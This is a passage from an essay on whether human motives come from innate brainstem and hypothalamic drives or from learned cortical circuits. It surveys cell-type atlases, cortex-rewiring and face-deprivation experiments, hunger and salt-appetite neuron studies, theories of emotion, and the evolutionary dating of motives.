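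Their evidence comes from atlases of the whole mouse brain. To make one, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, then group cells with similar activity into types. They found the greatest variety of types in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a group of structures close to the striatum). Neuroscientists had expected great variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but they, like the striatum and hippocampus, consist largely of the same types repeated, with modest local differences.

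Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law. If a region has *N* neurons of *T* types, then

*T* = *aN*^*b*

where *a* is a constant and the exponent *b* determines how quickly variety increases with size. Taking logarithms gives log *T* = log *a* + *b* log *N*, so *b* is the slope of a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For regions of the mouse brain, the slope is much steeper in the steering subsystem. In the learning subsystem *b* is below 1, so a region can be enormous and still have few types, whereas in the steering subsystem *b* is above 1, so the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exponents were 0.5 and 1.2. A region with 100 times as many neurons would then have 10 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 250 times as many in the steering subsystem.

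Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning circuit gains capacity from more copies of the same parts, much as engineers can enlarge a neural network without redesigning it. This might explain how the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. Steering circuits deal with different problems that need different parts. The circuit for swallowing, for example, would be of little use for falling asleep. It has to control dozens of muscles in a precise order and coordinate with breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

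Like Byrnes, they argue that the division between the subsystems is computational, since both are ancient. They also place compassion and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, so the division doesn't separate animal urges from human ideals.

The variety of cell types is well supported, because several atlases agree on it, but its meaning is much less certain. The retina has dozens of distinct cell types, many of which carry out a specific visual computation, yet it has no drives. A varied region may therefore perform many fixed computations without setting any goals. The thalamus is also among the most varied regions, but Chen and Macosko put it in neither subsystem, and Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to help the cortex learn.

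Inferring how brains evolved by comparing regions within one species is also risky. The cortex has gained new cell types as well as more copies of existing ones, and *Spatial omics in the AI era* describes some types that only primates have. Cell types also reflect more than genetic instructions. NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* reports that new types keep forming in young animals, especially around the time their eyes open. In one of the studies it covers, removing newborn mice's eyes made the mix of cell types in their visual areas more like the mix in neighbouring areas.

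Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper applies his theory to new data and does not confirm it independently. To establish what a type of cell does, researchers have to switch it on or off and see what changes, as Baier's team did with the deer mice and other laboratories have done for drives such as thirst.

### Whether the cortex starts out useless

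Byrnes's claim that the cortex has to learn everything it does is the most disputed part of his account. Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised mechanisms for particular problems, and would probably reject the claim. Byrnes relies partly on the fact that areas of the cortex look alike. If they all run roughly the same procedure, the differences between seeing, planning and speaking presumably come from what each area has learned.

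In the 1980s Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this directly by operating on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eye. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly.

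The team later rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere could detect them. When a light then appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights, so they apparently saw it with cortex that normally handles sound. This is strong evidence that an area's input largely determines what it does. But the untidy arrangement suggests that the auditory cortex kept some features of its own, and the experiment involved only sensory areas, which may be easier to swap than others.

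Faces are a harder test, because recognising them matters so much to monkeys and people that one might expect an inherited mechanism. Adult macaques normally have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard Medical School reported that three macaques they had raised without any sight of a face, using carers who wore masks, had no face patches. The monkeys had patches for hands, which they had seen every day, and they looked at hands more than at faces.

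In an earlier study, from 2008, the Japanese researcher Yoichi Sugita found that monkeys raised without seeing faces still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Byrnes could explain this with a steering circuit that draws attention to faces, which Byrnes thinks human newborns have in the brainstem. The cortex would then learn about faces because the animal keeps looking at them. But the Harvard monkeys should have had the same circuit, and they preferred hands. Perhaps the preference for faces fades if an infant sees none for long enough, but neither study shows whether it does. Only the Harvard team scanned the cortex, and the missing face patches are evidence against an inherited face area that develops regardless of what the animal sees.

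The cortex still has some order at birth. Arcaro and Livingstone also scanned newborn macaques and found that their visual areas formed maps, in which neighbouring patches of cortex correspond to neighbouring parts of the visual scene. This would refute the claim that the cortex starts as a blank slate, but not Byrnes's view. He expects genes to specify the cortex's large-scale wiring and accepts that some learning may happen in the womb. His view would be refuted by evidence that the cortex produces useful behaviour it hasn't learned.

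Zador's newborn colt is not an example if its brainstem and spinal cord control its first steps. In human babies, according to a 2023 paper that Byrnes cites, the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues in imitation of an adult or in response to anything interesting. Babies are easier to test at three months, but by then they have had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

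The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Byrnes's. Genes determine much of the cortex's layout, and experience supplies much of what it represents, but nobody has shown that the cortex is useless until it learns. The weaker claim may be enough for the argument about AI. A general learning circuit can serve very different goals, just as one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on what it gets points for. If engineers copied only the brain's learning circuits, the result would have no hunger and no fear of hawks, as Hawkins expects. But they would still have to give it some training signal, and the biology of the cortex does little to limit what that signal could reward.

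## Innate drives and the evidence that they motivate people

According to the Source premise, older brain structures supply human motives. A structure's age doesn't reliably indicate what it does, so the version worth testing is that human motives come from circuits with genetically specified functions, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

People use the word "instinct" for several different things. A reflex is a fixed response to a particular stimulus, such as coughing when soup enters the airway. An innate drive, such as hunger, makes some states rewarding or aversive without any learning, but doesn't determine how a person responds to them. A goal is a state that someone works towards, such as having soup on the table by half past eight, and it may be learned, assigned by someone else or derived from a drive. Emotion is harder to define. Most researchers would include bodily changes,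 a readiness to act and usually a feeling, as when someone smells burning and jumps up in alarm, but they disagree about which of these is essential.

In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut rats' brains just above the midbrain, which disconnected the brainstem from the hypothalamus, striatum and cortex. The rats still licked their lips at sugar, gaped at bitter tastes and swallowed food placed in their mouths. But they never looked for food, and would have starved beside a full dish. Because reflexes alone can produce such responses to food, a practical test for a drive is whether an animal will learn an arbitrary action to satisfy it, such as pressing a metal lever, which no gene could have prepared it for.

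### From a bodily need to a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for how a bodily need could train a learning system. They treat each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, as having a set point. The drive, *D*, is the distance from that set point, and the reward, *r*, is however much an outcome shortens the distance:

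*r* = *D*(now) − *D*(next)

The reward value of a snack depends on the state of the person eating it. Suppose that the set point for blood sugar is 100 and a snack adds 20 points. Someone at 70 is 30 points away before the snack and 10 points away after it, so the reward is 30 − 10 = +20. Someone at 95 starts 5 points away and overshoots to 115, which is 15 points away, so the reward is 5 − 15 = −10.

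This simple version has an obvious fault. A person at 50 would also get +20, although food is usually more rewarding the hungrier we are. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula deals with this by bending the scale:

*D* = (|*h*₁* − *h*₁|^*n* + |*h*₂* − *h*₂|^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

Each *h* is the current level of one variable and each *h** is its set point. The simple version has *n* = *m* = 1, but to match how animals behave, *n* has to be larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for instance, the formula squares a single variable's distance from its set point. The snack is worth 30² − 10² = 800 to someone at 70 and 50² − 30² = 1,600 to someone at 50. A strong need also lowers the value of meeting a different one. If the person at 70 were very thirsty too, with a water balance 50 points from its set point, the snack would be worth only about 155.

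In this model, animals also have a reason to value later rewards less than earlier ones. Over a day, the rewards add up to *D*(start) − *D*(end), because the distances in between cancel out. An animal that weighed all rewards equally would gain just as much by letting its blood sugar crash and recover as by keeping it steady. If later rewards count for less, the reward from recovering doesn't make up for the earlier loss from the crash. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

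They also apply the model to an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to correct a disturbance before it happened. Unlike a simple thermostat, a learning system with this reward can do the same.

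Hamidi and Deacon (2026) object in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that bodily variables have lethal limits. An animal can't make up for fatal overheating by eating well, so they think a drive is more like a requirement the animal must meet than a quantity it tries to maximise. They also point out that the model takes the set points as given and doesn't explain how evolution produced them. The formula is easiest to apply to things like salt and sugar. Nobody knows whether curiosity has a set point, or what it would be.

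### Hunger without an empty stomach

The formula shows how a drive could motivate an animal. To test whether one does, researchers have to change the drive and nothing else. They can do this for hunger with AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when the body runs short of energy. Researchers can genetically engineer these cells to respond to light, then switch them on through an optical fibre. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that switching on only 800 of them made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice had no training, and they ate rather than drank.

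Later recordings showed that in a hungry mouse, the activity of AgRP neurons drops sharply within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, so it was unclear how these neurons could cause eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, switched the neurons on in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then stopped the stimulation and put food in. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food, and every mouse did so on its first trial. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams.

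The mice also worked for food. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed a lever for food an average of 223 times, though each pellet required more presses than the last. They pressed a lever that delivered nothing an average of 28 times. So besides triggering chewing, these neurons make the mouse value food, and it uses what it has learned to get it.

Not all drives work the same way. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice that had water in front of them, the mice licked about 508 times, compared with 3 for mice without stimulation. But stimulating the neurons for an hour beforehand did not change how much the mice drank later. Researchers also disagree about what hunger neurons contribute. Chen and colleagues found the neurons' activity rewarding in itself, whereas Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues had reported in 2015 that mice avoid flavours and places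 they associate with it. The 2015 result fits the homeostatic formula better, since moving away from a set point should feel bad.

*Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but mice that lose the same neurons soon after birth eat almost normally. A young brain can evidently develop another way to control eating, so a drive can be innate without depending on one particular set of cells.

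### Wanting a taste that had always been disgusting

A hungry mouse might seek food because it remembers that food was good. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ruled out that explanation by using something that their rats had only ever found disgusting.

Researchers put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. Soon afterwards, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater into each rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and another lever came before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

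The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but without salt. The rats approached it at once, sniffed it and gnawed it. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they partly resumed avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

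The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, but they cannot have learned that salt is good for an animal short of sodium. An innate drive had to supply that part. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from an earlier model. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

*V* = *r* + log *κ*

where *V* is the current pull of the cue, *r* is its learned value and *κ* (kappa) represents the state of the body. In the normal state *κ* is 1, log *κ* is 0 and the rat acts on what it has learned. If *r* were −2 and a shortage raised *κ* to 100, *V* would be −2 + 4.6 = +2.6, and the rat would approach. Simply amplifying the learned value would not work, since a dislike multiplied by 100 is a stronger dislike. The change must also be specific to salt, or the rats would have run to every lever.

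*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a similar reversal in rats' dopamine neurons, the midbrain cells that send reward signals to the striatum. A salty taste lowered their activity in normal rats and raised it sharply in rats short of sodium. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives warmth as an everyday example of the same kind of interaction, since it is more pleasant when we are cold.

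Robinson and Berridge note, however, that in other experiments, rats that had to remember the results of their own past actions did not seek salt until they had tasted it again in the new state. A drive can transform the appeal of a cue in front of the animal, but it may not motivate every plan that would satisfy it.

### Care for the young

Hunger and salt appetite are easy cases for Source because they concern the body's chemistry. Parental care is a better test because people expect AI to lack that motive.

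Virgin male mice usually attack pups. According to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, males that live with a pregnant female attack them less during the pregnancy and not at all after the birth. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) identified neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that become active when either sex looks after pups. These neurons contain the signalling molecule galanin, and destroying them severely impaired parental behaviour. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that activating these neurons in virgin males suppressed attacks.

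*Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* reports that silencing another group of hypothalamic neurons in virgin males reduced their attacks on pups, though not on adult intruders, without making them more parental. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) examines where the galanin neurons send their signals. One pathway affected grooming, and another, to a region that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. Climbing the barrier, like pressing the lever in the hunger experiment, shows that the mouse wants to be with the pups and isn't just responding to one right in front of it.

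Experience also affects how females treat pups. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* reports that destroying the galanin neurons made virgin females attack pups but did not have this effect on females that had mated.

### How much of this applies to people

The human hypothalamus has much the same main parts as a mouse's, but researchers cannot ethically destroy parts of it to study the effects, so the closest substitute is evidence from rare illnesses. Fat tissue releases a hormone called leptin, which quietens AgRP neurons. A few children inherit a fault that leaves them without leptin, and they are ravenous from infancy. In 1999, Sadaf Farooqi, Stephen O'Rahilly and colleagues in Cambridge reported on a nine-year-old girl with this condition who weighed 94 kilograms. With daily leptin injections, she ate far less and lost about 16 kilograms in a year, though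 she had learned nothing new about food. Her case is among the most direct human evidence that a chemical signal to the hypothalamus sets how much a person wants to eat.

Drugs provide weaker evidence. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that drugs in the same family as the popular weight-loss injections quieten AgRP neurons in mice, and that reactivating the neurons partly restores eating. The drugs also reduce appetite in people, but they act on several parts of the body, so the drop in appetite alone does not show that they work through these neurons in people.

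The best human evidence for an innate salt drive is a case Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described in 1940. A boy of three and a half had diseased adrenal glands, so his body could not retain sodium. He ate salt by itself, and "salt" was among the first words he learned. He died after about a week in hospital on an ordinary diet. Healthy adults who lose sodium do not usually develop such a strong craving, so this drive may work less well in most people than in rats.

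The animal findings on parental care are the least certain to apply to humans. Childless men do not normally attack babies, and people adopt children they are not biologically related to. Humans may well have a similar circuit, but no experiment has shown what it adds to what people learn about being a parent.

A few patients have described what they felt during electrical stimulation of the brain, which mice cannot do. In 2022 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford described a patient whose doctors had implanted electrodes, including one in the hypothalamus, to investigate epilepsy. Stimulation near a part of the hypothalamus that triggers attacks in other animals made the patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites this case and others in which stimulating the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair and extreme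 generosity.

These cases suggest that old circuits can affect feelings as sophisticated as shame, but they do not show that the feelings originate there. Single pulses to the hypothalamus of Parvizi's patient set off responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of the cortex, any of which might have contributed. Stimulating other regions can also produce wants. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes a man who saw green pastures and longed to go there while his amygdala was being stimulated. In 2013 Parvizi's group stimulated part of the cingulate cortex in two patients, and both described feeling that they faced a challenge and were determined to get through it. If producing a motive by stimulating a region were enough to show that the motive originates there, the cortex would also count as a source.

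Rats without a cortex still eat, drink and mate, and the young ones play. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp once gave each of 16 students two rats, one normal and one whose cortex he had removed when it was an infant, and asked which was which. After watching them for two hours, 12 students chose wrongly, apparently because the rats without a cortex were livelier.

Some children are born with fluid where nearly all of their cortex should be, a condition called hydranencephaly. In 2007, the Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker described a week he had spent with five of these children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. The children smiled and laughed, and fussed or arched their backs when something displeased them. They also responded differently to familiar people and strangers. Merker concluded that they were conscious, which many neurologists doubt. Some children with the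 condition still have a little cortex, and carers can read too much into a smile. But if Merker's descriptions are roughly right, liking and disliking can survive the loss of the cortex. Nobody has reported such a child making a plan. Both observations are what we would expect if steering circuits provide the drives and learning circuits provide most of the goals.

### How a circuit without concepts could make someone want to be popular

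Hunger neurons respond to leptin and other chemical signals, but no chemical in the blood tracks popularity. To know whether she is popular, a person has to understand remarks, glances and invitations, which she learns to do after birth. The hypothalamus has no access to that understanding, so it is unclear how it could reward her for being popular. The cortex also cannot learn on its own that popularity is good, because something has to supply the reward it learns from.

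In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says he believes that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. He argues that children want admiration from a very young age, and that adults want it even when it brings them nothing. He would be much happier to hear that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He also notes that the desire seems to exist in every culture but is nearly absent in some psychopaths, whereas practically everyone learns useful habits such as scratching an itch with a fingernail.

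Much of this rests on introspection and everyday observation, and learning might explain it instead. Babies get milk, warmth and comfort from people who smile at them, so they might learn to value smiles. Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys in the 1950s count against the simplest form of that idea. The monkeys spent most of the day clinging to a soft cloth model of a mother, even when a bare wire model provided all their milk. At least some of their liking for contact therefore did not come from being fed, but liking soft cloth is very different from wanting admiration.

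Goslings show how genes could link a reward to something learned. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother but possibly a boot or a box, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like during those hours, and that its signal trains another circuit to recognise the particular object, after which the training stops. Genes can wire the trained circuit's output to a reward in advance because they specify where the output goes, even though they can't specify which object it will represent.

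*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) presents his proposal for people. Suppose the woman shares her soup with a neighbour, who tastes it, looks up and smiles.

1. Circuits in the woman's brainstem respond to a face turning towards her and produce a signal that means, in effect, "another person".
2. Her attention jumps to the neighbour and, for a fraction of a second, leaves the sensations of her own body.
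3. Over her lifetime, another circuit has learned which thoughts go with her own pleasure. The thought of the neighbour's pleasure is similar enough to activate it.
4. Her hypothalamus receives the pleasure signal together with the "another person" signal. If other circuits have marked the neighbour as a friend, the combination produces a reward. If they have marked the neighbour as an enemy, it produces displeasure.

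This would explain compassion and spite with one circuit. Byrnes thinks it also explains the wish for approval, because somebody who turns to look at the woman is usually thinking about her. The circuit is therefore most active when she notices how other people feel *about her*. Her cortex learns what leads to such moments, eventually including whatever makes people popular in her town or school, so the hypothalamus doesn't need a concept of popularity.

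This solution is ingenious but untested. Byrnes has not located the "another person" signal, and guesses that it may be in the same part of the hypothalamus as the galanin neurons. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His account also implies that these instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. This gives experimenters something to look for, but until they find it, Source remains incomplete on the most distinctively human motives.

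### What people inherit when they inherit emotions

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether emotions such as fear and anger are inherited. Panksepp thought that mammals share seven emotional systems in the older parts of the brain, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (the distress of separation) and play. His main evidence was that stimulating certain places beneath the cortex makes animals behave in organised, emotional ways, and that they will work to turn the stimulation on or off. He concluded that the stimulation feels good or bad to them.

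Joseph LeDoux of New York University traced the circuits through which rats learn to react to danger. He came to regret calling them fear circuits and now calls them survival circuits. They detect threats and prepare the body, but he thinks the conscious feeling of fear depends on the cortex. For example, people who report feeling nothing can still have bodily reactions to threatening pictures shown too briefly for them to see.

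Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University argues that people inherit mechanisms that keep the body in balance, along with simple feelings of pleasantness, unpleasantness and agitation. She thinks the brain turns these feelings into emotions such as fear or jealousy using concepts it learns from other people. She points out that no emotion has a consistent set of bodily changes. For example, across many studies, frightened people's hearts may speed up, slow down or do neither.

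The shame that Parvizi's patient felt fits all three views, so it does little to decide between them. Panksepp could take it as a raw feeling produced by an old system. LeDoux could point to the signals that reached the cortex, and Barrett could say that the patient felt something very unpleasant and understood it as shame. Stimulating a place associated with rage in other animals produced no anger in this person, which seems awkward for Panksepp, but the evidence comes from one electrode in one patient.

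Each view permits a different version of Source. If Panksepp is right, people inherit a fairly specific motive to care for others, and a machine without that system lacks something definite. Dominance is not among his seven systems, however. If LeDoux is right, an inherited circuit can make someone avoid danger without any feeling, so whether someone has a motive is a separate question from whether they have an emotion. A conscious dread of death would then depend a lot on the cortex. If Barrett is right, people inherit bodily needs, which their culture shapes into the motives they name, so dominance and jealousy are not themselves inherited. All three can accept that the woman's hunger is innate, but they disagree about how specifically evolution shaped other motives.

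### Whether every motive traces back to a drive

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* claims that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. "Indirectly" might mean only that people would not have come to want anything without some drive to start the learning. That is plausible, since a learning circuit with no signal of good or bad has no basis for ranking outcomes. Or it might mean, more strongly, that every desire still serves a drive now.

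In 1937 the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport argued that motives can outlive the needs that produced them. In his example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes rich, and still longs for the sea in retirement. Allport thought the longing had become a motive in its own right. A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the sea still offers the man something innately rewarding, such as novelty or memories of his friends. But as long as nobody has a complete list of innate drives, a defender can make this reply about any motive.

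In Byrnes's theory, the brain keeps checking its expectations against the rewards that arrive, so a learned attraction should fade when the rewards stop. A desire that stayed strong for decades without any innate reward would be evidence against the theory. But researchers could recognise such a case only if they knew that no innate drive was being satisfied, and they can't yet measure that for social drives.

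If the woman is fasting for her religion, her family's approval, guilt, or a sense that God is watching might keep her out of the kitchen, and Byrnes could trace all of these to the same social drive. He may be right, but no innate drive determines which month to fast in or what counts as breaking the fast, and someone with the same hypothalamus who was raised elsewhere would not want to fast at all. Learning and culture certainly create new goals, but whether they can also create a motive that no longer depends on any innate drive is an open question.

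The evidence that innate drives are a source of motivation is therefore strong for hunger, thirst and pain, fairly good for parental care in mice, and mostly theoretical for the desire to be admired or to be just. This is enough to reject the idea that all human motives are learned, but it doesn't establish that a mind without innate drives could have no motives. The experiments show that drives can produce wanting in animals that have them, and none of them tests whether anything else could.

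## What the Paleolithic could have changed

Hunger can be innate without having evolved in the Paleolithic. Read narrowly, the Ancestry premise is that the relevant traits evolved in that period, which biologists can check, at least roughly, against living animals, fossils and DNA.

### An environment that is not a place

Those ancestral conditions are usually called the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", or EEA. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the term in the 1960s while trying to explain why small children stay close to their mothers, and he applied it to other animals too. His *Attachment and loss* (1969) gives the example of a honey bee, which flies towards a yellow or blue flower shape until it is a centimetre away, settles if the smell is right, and starts to suck when it touches parts of a certain shape. If a chemical spray hides the smell, the bee leaves without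 the nectar. The bee's EEA is the environment in which this sequence works, one with flowers of the right colours, smells and shapes.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) defines the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a statistical composite of the features of past environments that affected a particular adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met each feature and how much it affected their reproduction. The EEA in this sense "is not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". A drought that comes once in thirty years could therefore count for more than the twenty-nine ordinary years if it kills most of the people who cannot store fat.

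Under this definition, each adaptation has its own EEA, so the one for the human eye differs from the one for language. Tooby and Cosmides nevertheless used "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human EEA, because nearly all the adaptations of modern humans had reached their present form by the end of that epoch, with a few exceptions such as the ability of some adults to digest milk. The Pleistocene lasted from about 2.6 million to 11,700 years ago and covers most of the Paleolithic. *From computers to cultivation* observes that, in practice, evolutionary psychologists often treat the EEA as the Pleistocene habitats of East and Southern Africa.

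The anthropologist Robert Foley objects to this practice in *An Evolutionary and Chronological Framework for Human Social Behaviour* (1996). He argues that the human EEA is "by no means unitary", because different parts of our social behaviour evolved tens of millions of years apart. He also doubts that hunting and gathering, in the form anthropologists know it, is old enough to be the natural human condition. By his dates, modern hunter-gatherers had lived in Africa for about 100,000 years, in Europe for 35,000 and in the Americas for perhaps less than 20,000. Compared with those figures, farming looks less like a brief aberration, and Foley thinks it may also have shaped us.

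William Irons, another anthropologist, proposed in 1998 that researchers drop the term and speak of an "adaptively relevant environment", meaning only those features that a given adaptation needs to work. A hunger for sugar depends on sugar being scarce, but not on whether there are lions. This is close to what Tooby and Cosmides had already said, so the disagreement is mainly about how people use the idea. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, consider the idea safest where researchers can point to something that stayed fairly constant throughout human evolution and then changed, such as the worms that lived in nearly everyone's gut until rich countries got rid of them.

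### How varied the Stone Age was

Early humans lived in very different environments. *Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago and survived in a wide range of conditions for more than a million years. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions* calls it "a flexible generalist". *The earliest Pleistocene record of a large-bodied hominin from the Levant* contrasts two of the oldest human sites outside Africa. Dmanisi, in Georgia, was dry, open grassland, while 'Ubeidiya, in the Jordan Valley, was warmer and wetter, with closed woodland.

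The climate also changed. Elton, in *Environments, Adaptation and Evolutionary Medicine*, describes evidence from fossil lakes that Africa switched rapidly between arid and humid periods, and notes that some warm spells during the ice ages may have begun within a few decades. Our own species spread into still more habitats. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* dates the start of this expansion to about 70,000 years ago, when people in Africa began to use both equatorial forest and desert more.

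According to the variability selection hypothesis, the changes themselves shaped us by favouring people who could cope with varied conditions. If so, the Paleolithic would have selected for learning more than for any fixed preference for savanna. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, a motive that helped only on grassland would have been of little use to descendants who lived in woodland. The conditions most likely to have shaped us are those that held nearly everywhere, such as the need for food, the danger from predators, the helplessness of babies and the presence of other people, all of which existed before the Paleolithic.

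Social life is harder to reconstruct. Many researchers have thought that Paleolithic people lived in small, fairly equal bands, largely because some present-day foragers do, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* gives this view some support. It finds that the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, resemble the Hadza and Ju/'hoansi in the size of their camps and how closely the members are related, although they live on different continents. But according to the same study, such groups may survive mainly on land too poor to farm, and they have long dealt with farmers and states. Elton mentions a British television programme that treated the !Kung, a group that includes the Ju/'hoansi, as Stone Age people by sending participants to a "Stone Age Fat Camp" with them.

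Other foragers have been far from equal. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast of America, where people lived without farming. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* reports David Wengrow and David Graeber's argument that late Paleolithic societies had both hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements. Nobody can tell from bones how equal Paleolithic societies were because, as *Whither dominance?* points out, behaviour leaves only fragmentary traces such as footprints and cut marks. That should make us suspicious of any account in which a specific Stone Age society produced a specific modern motive.

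### How old each motive is

Comparing living species is a better way to date motives. If fish, birds and mammals all have a drive, and the same circuits produce it, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor that lived before their lineages split. This gives a minimum age:

| Who shares the motive with us | Likely minimum age | Motives |
|---|---|---|
| Other vertebrates, including bony fish | Over 400 million years | Hunger, escape from danger, sex, aggression over resources and rank |
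| Other mammals | Roughly 200 million years | A mother's care for the young she suckles, an infant's distress when alone |
| Monkeys and other apes | 35 million years | Attachment to particular companions within a lasting group |
| Chimpanzees | 5 to 8 million years | Alliances among related males |
| No other species to the same degree | Between about 2 million and 40,000 years | Long care of slow-growing children, wide cooperation, teaching, following norms |

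The case is strongest for hunger. In *AgRP Neuron-Specific Ablation Represses Appetite, Energy Intake, and Somatic Growth*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2023) destroyed the AgRP neurons of zebrafish larvae, and the larvae had less appetite, ate less and grew less. The same type of neuron makes a well-fed mouse press a lever for food. *Appetite-Controlling Endocrine Systems in Teleosts* reports that the brain regions that control appetite in fish match those of mammals well in function, though less well in anatomy.

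Competition for rank is also very old. *Neuroendocrine Mechanisms Underlying Non-breeding Aggression* reports that members of every vertebrate class fight over limited resources, and that fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds have a counterpart to the network of brain regions that mammals use in social decisions. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that when researchers disrupted a group's hierarchy, most of the regions they identified in that network became more active in the second-ranked fish than in any of the others. That fish's aggression also tracked the network's activity more closely than lower-ranked fish's aggression did.

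Parts of the same network contribute to bonding and parental care in mammals, according to *Role of Habenula in Social and Reproductive Behaviors in Fish*. Some fish guard their eggs too, so care of some kind may be older than the table suggests, or may have evolved several times. The age of the chemistry involved doesn't show when the motive evolved. *Wolf–Dog–Human* traces the system that includes oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in mammalian bonding, back about 600 million years. At that time the system mainly kept the body in balance, and its social uses came hundreds of millions of years later.

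By Foley's count, all but one of more than 175 species of monkeys and apes live in groups with lasting relationships. The exception is the orang-utan, and even orang-utans seem to know their neighbours. He infers that the habit goes back to the common ancestor of monkeys and apes, at least 35 million years ago. The human preference for eating with friends rather than alone may therefore come from an animal that lived long before there were any apes.

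The Paleolithic could have made the most difference in the last row of the table. Foley's account of childhood starts from the energy that brains use, which is about 22 per cent of a resting human's total but only 8 per cent of a chimpanzee's. He estimates that by about 300,000 years ago, when brains had passed 1,000 grams, mothers could no longer have fed babies that grew at an ape's pace. Slower growth spread the energy demand over more years and left children dependent for longer. Any inherited disposition that kept adults interested in caring for a six-year-old would therefore have become more valuable.

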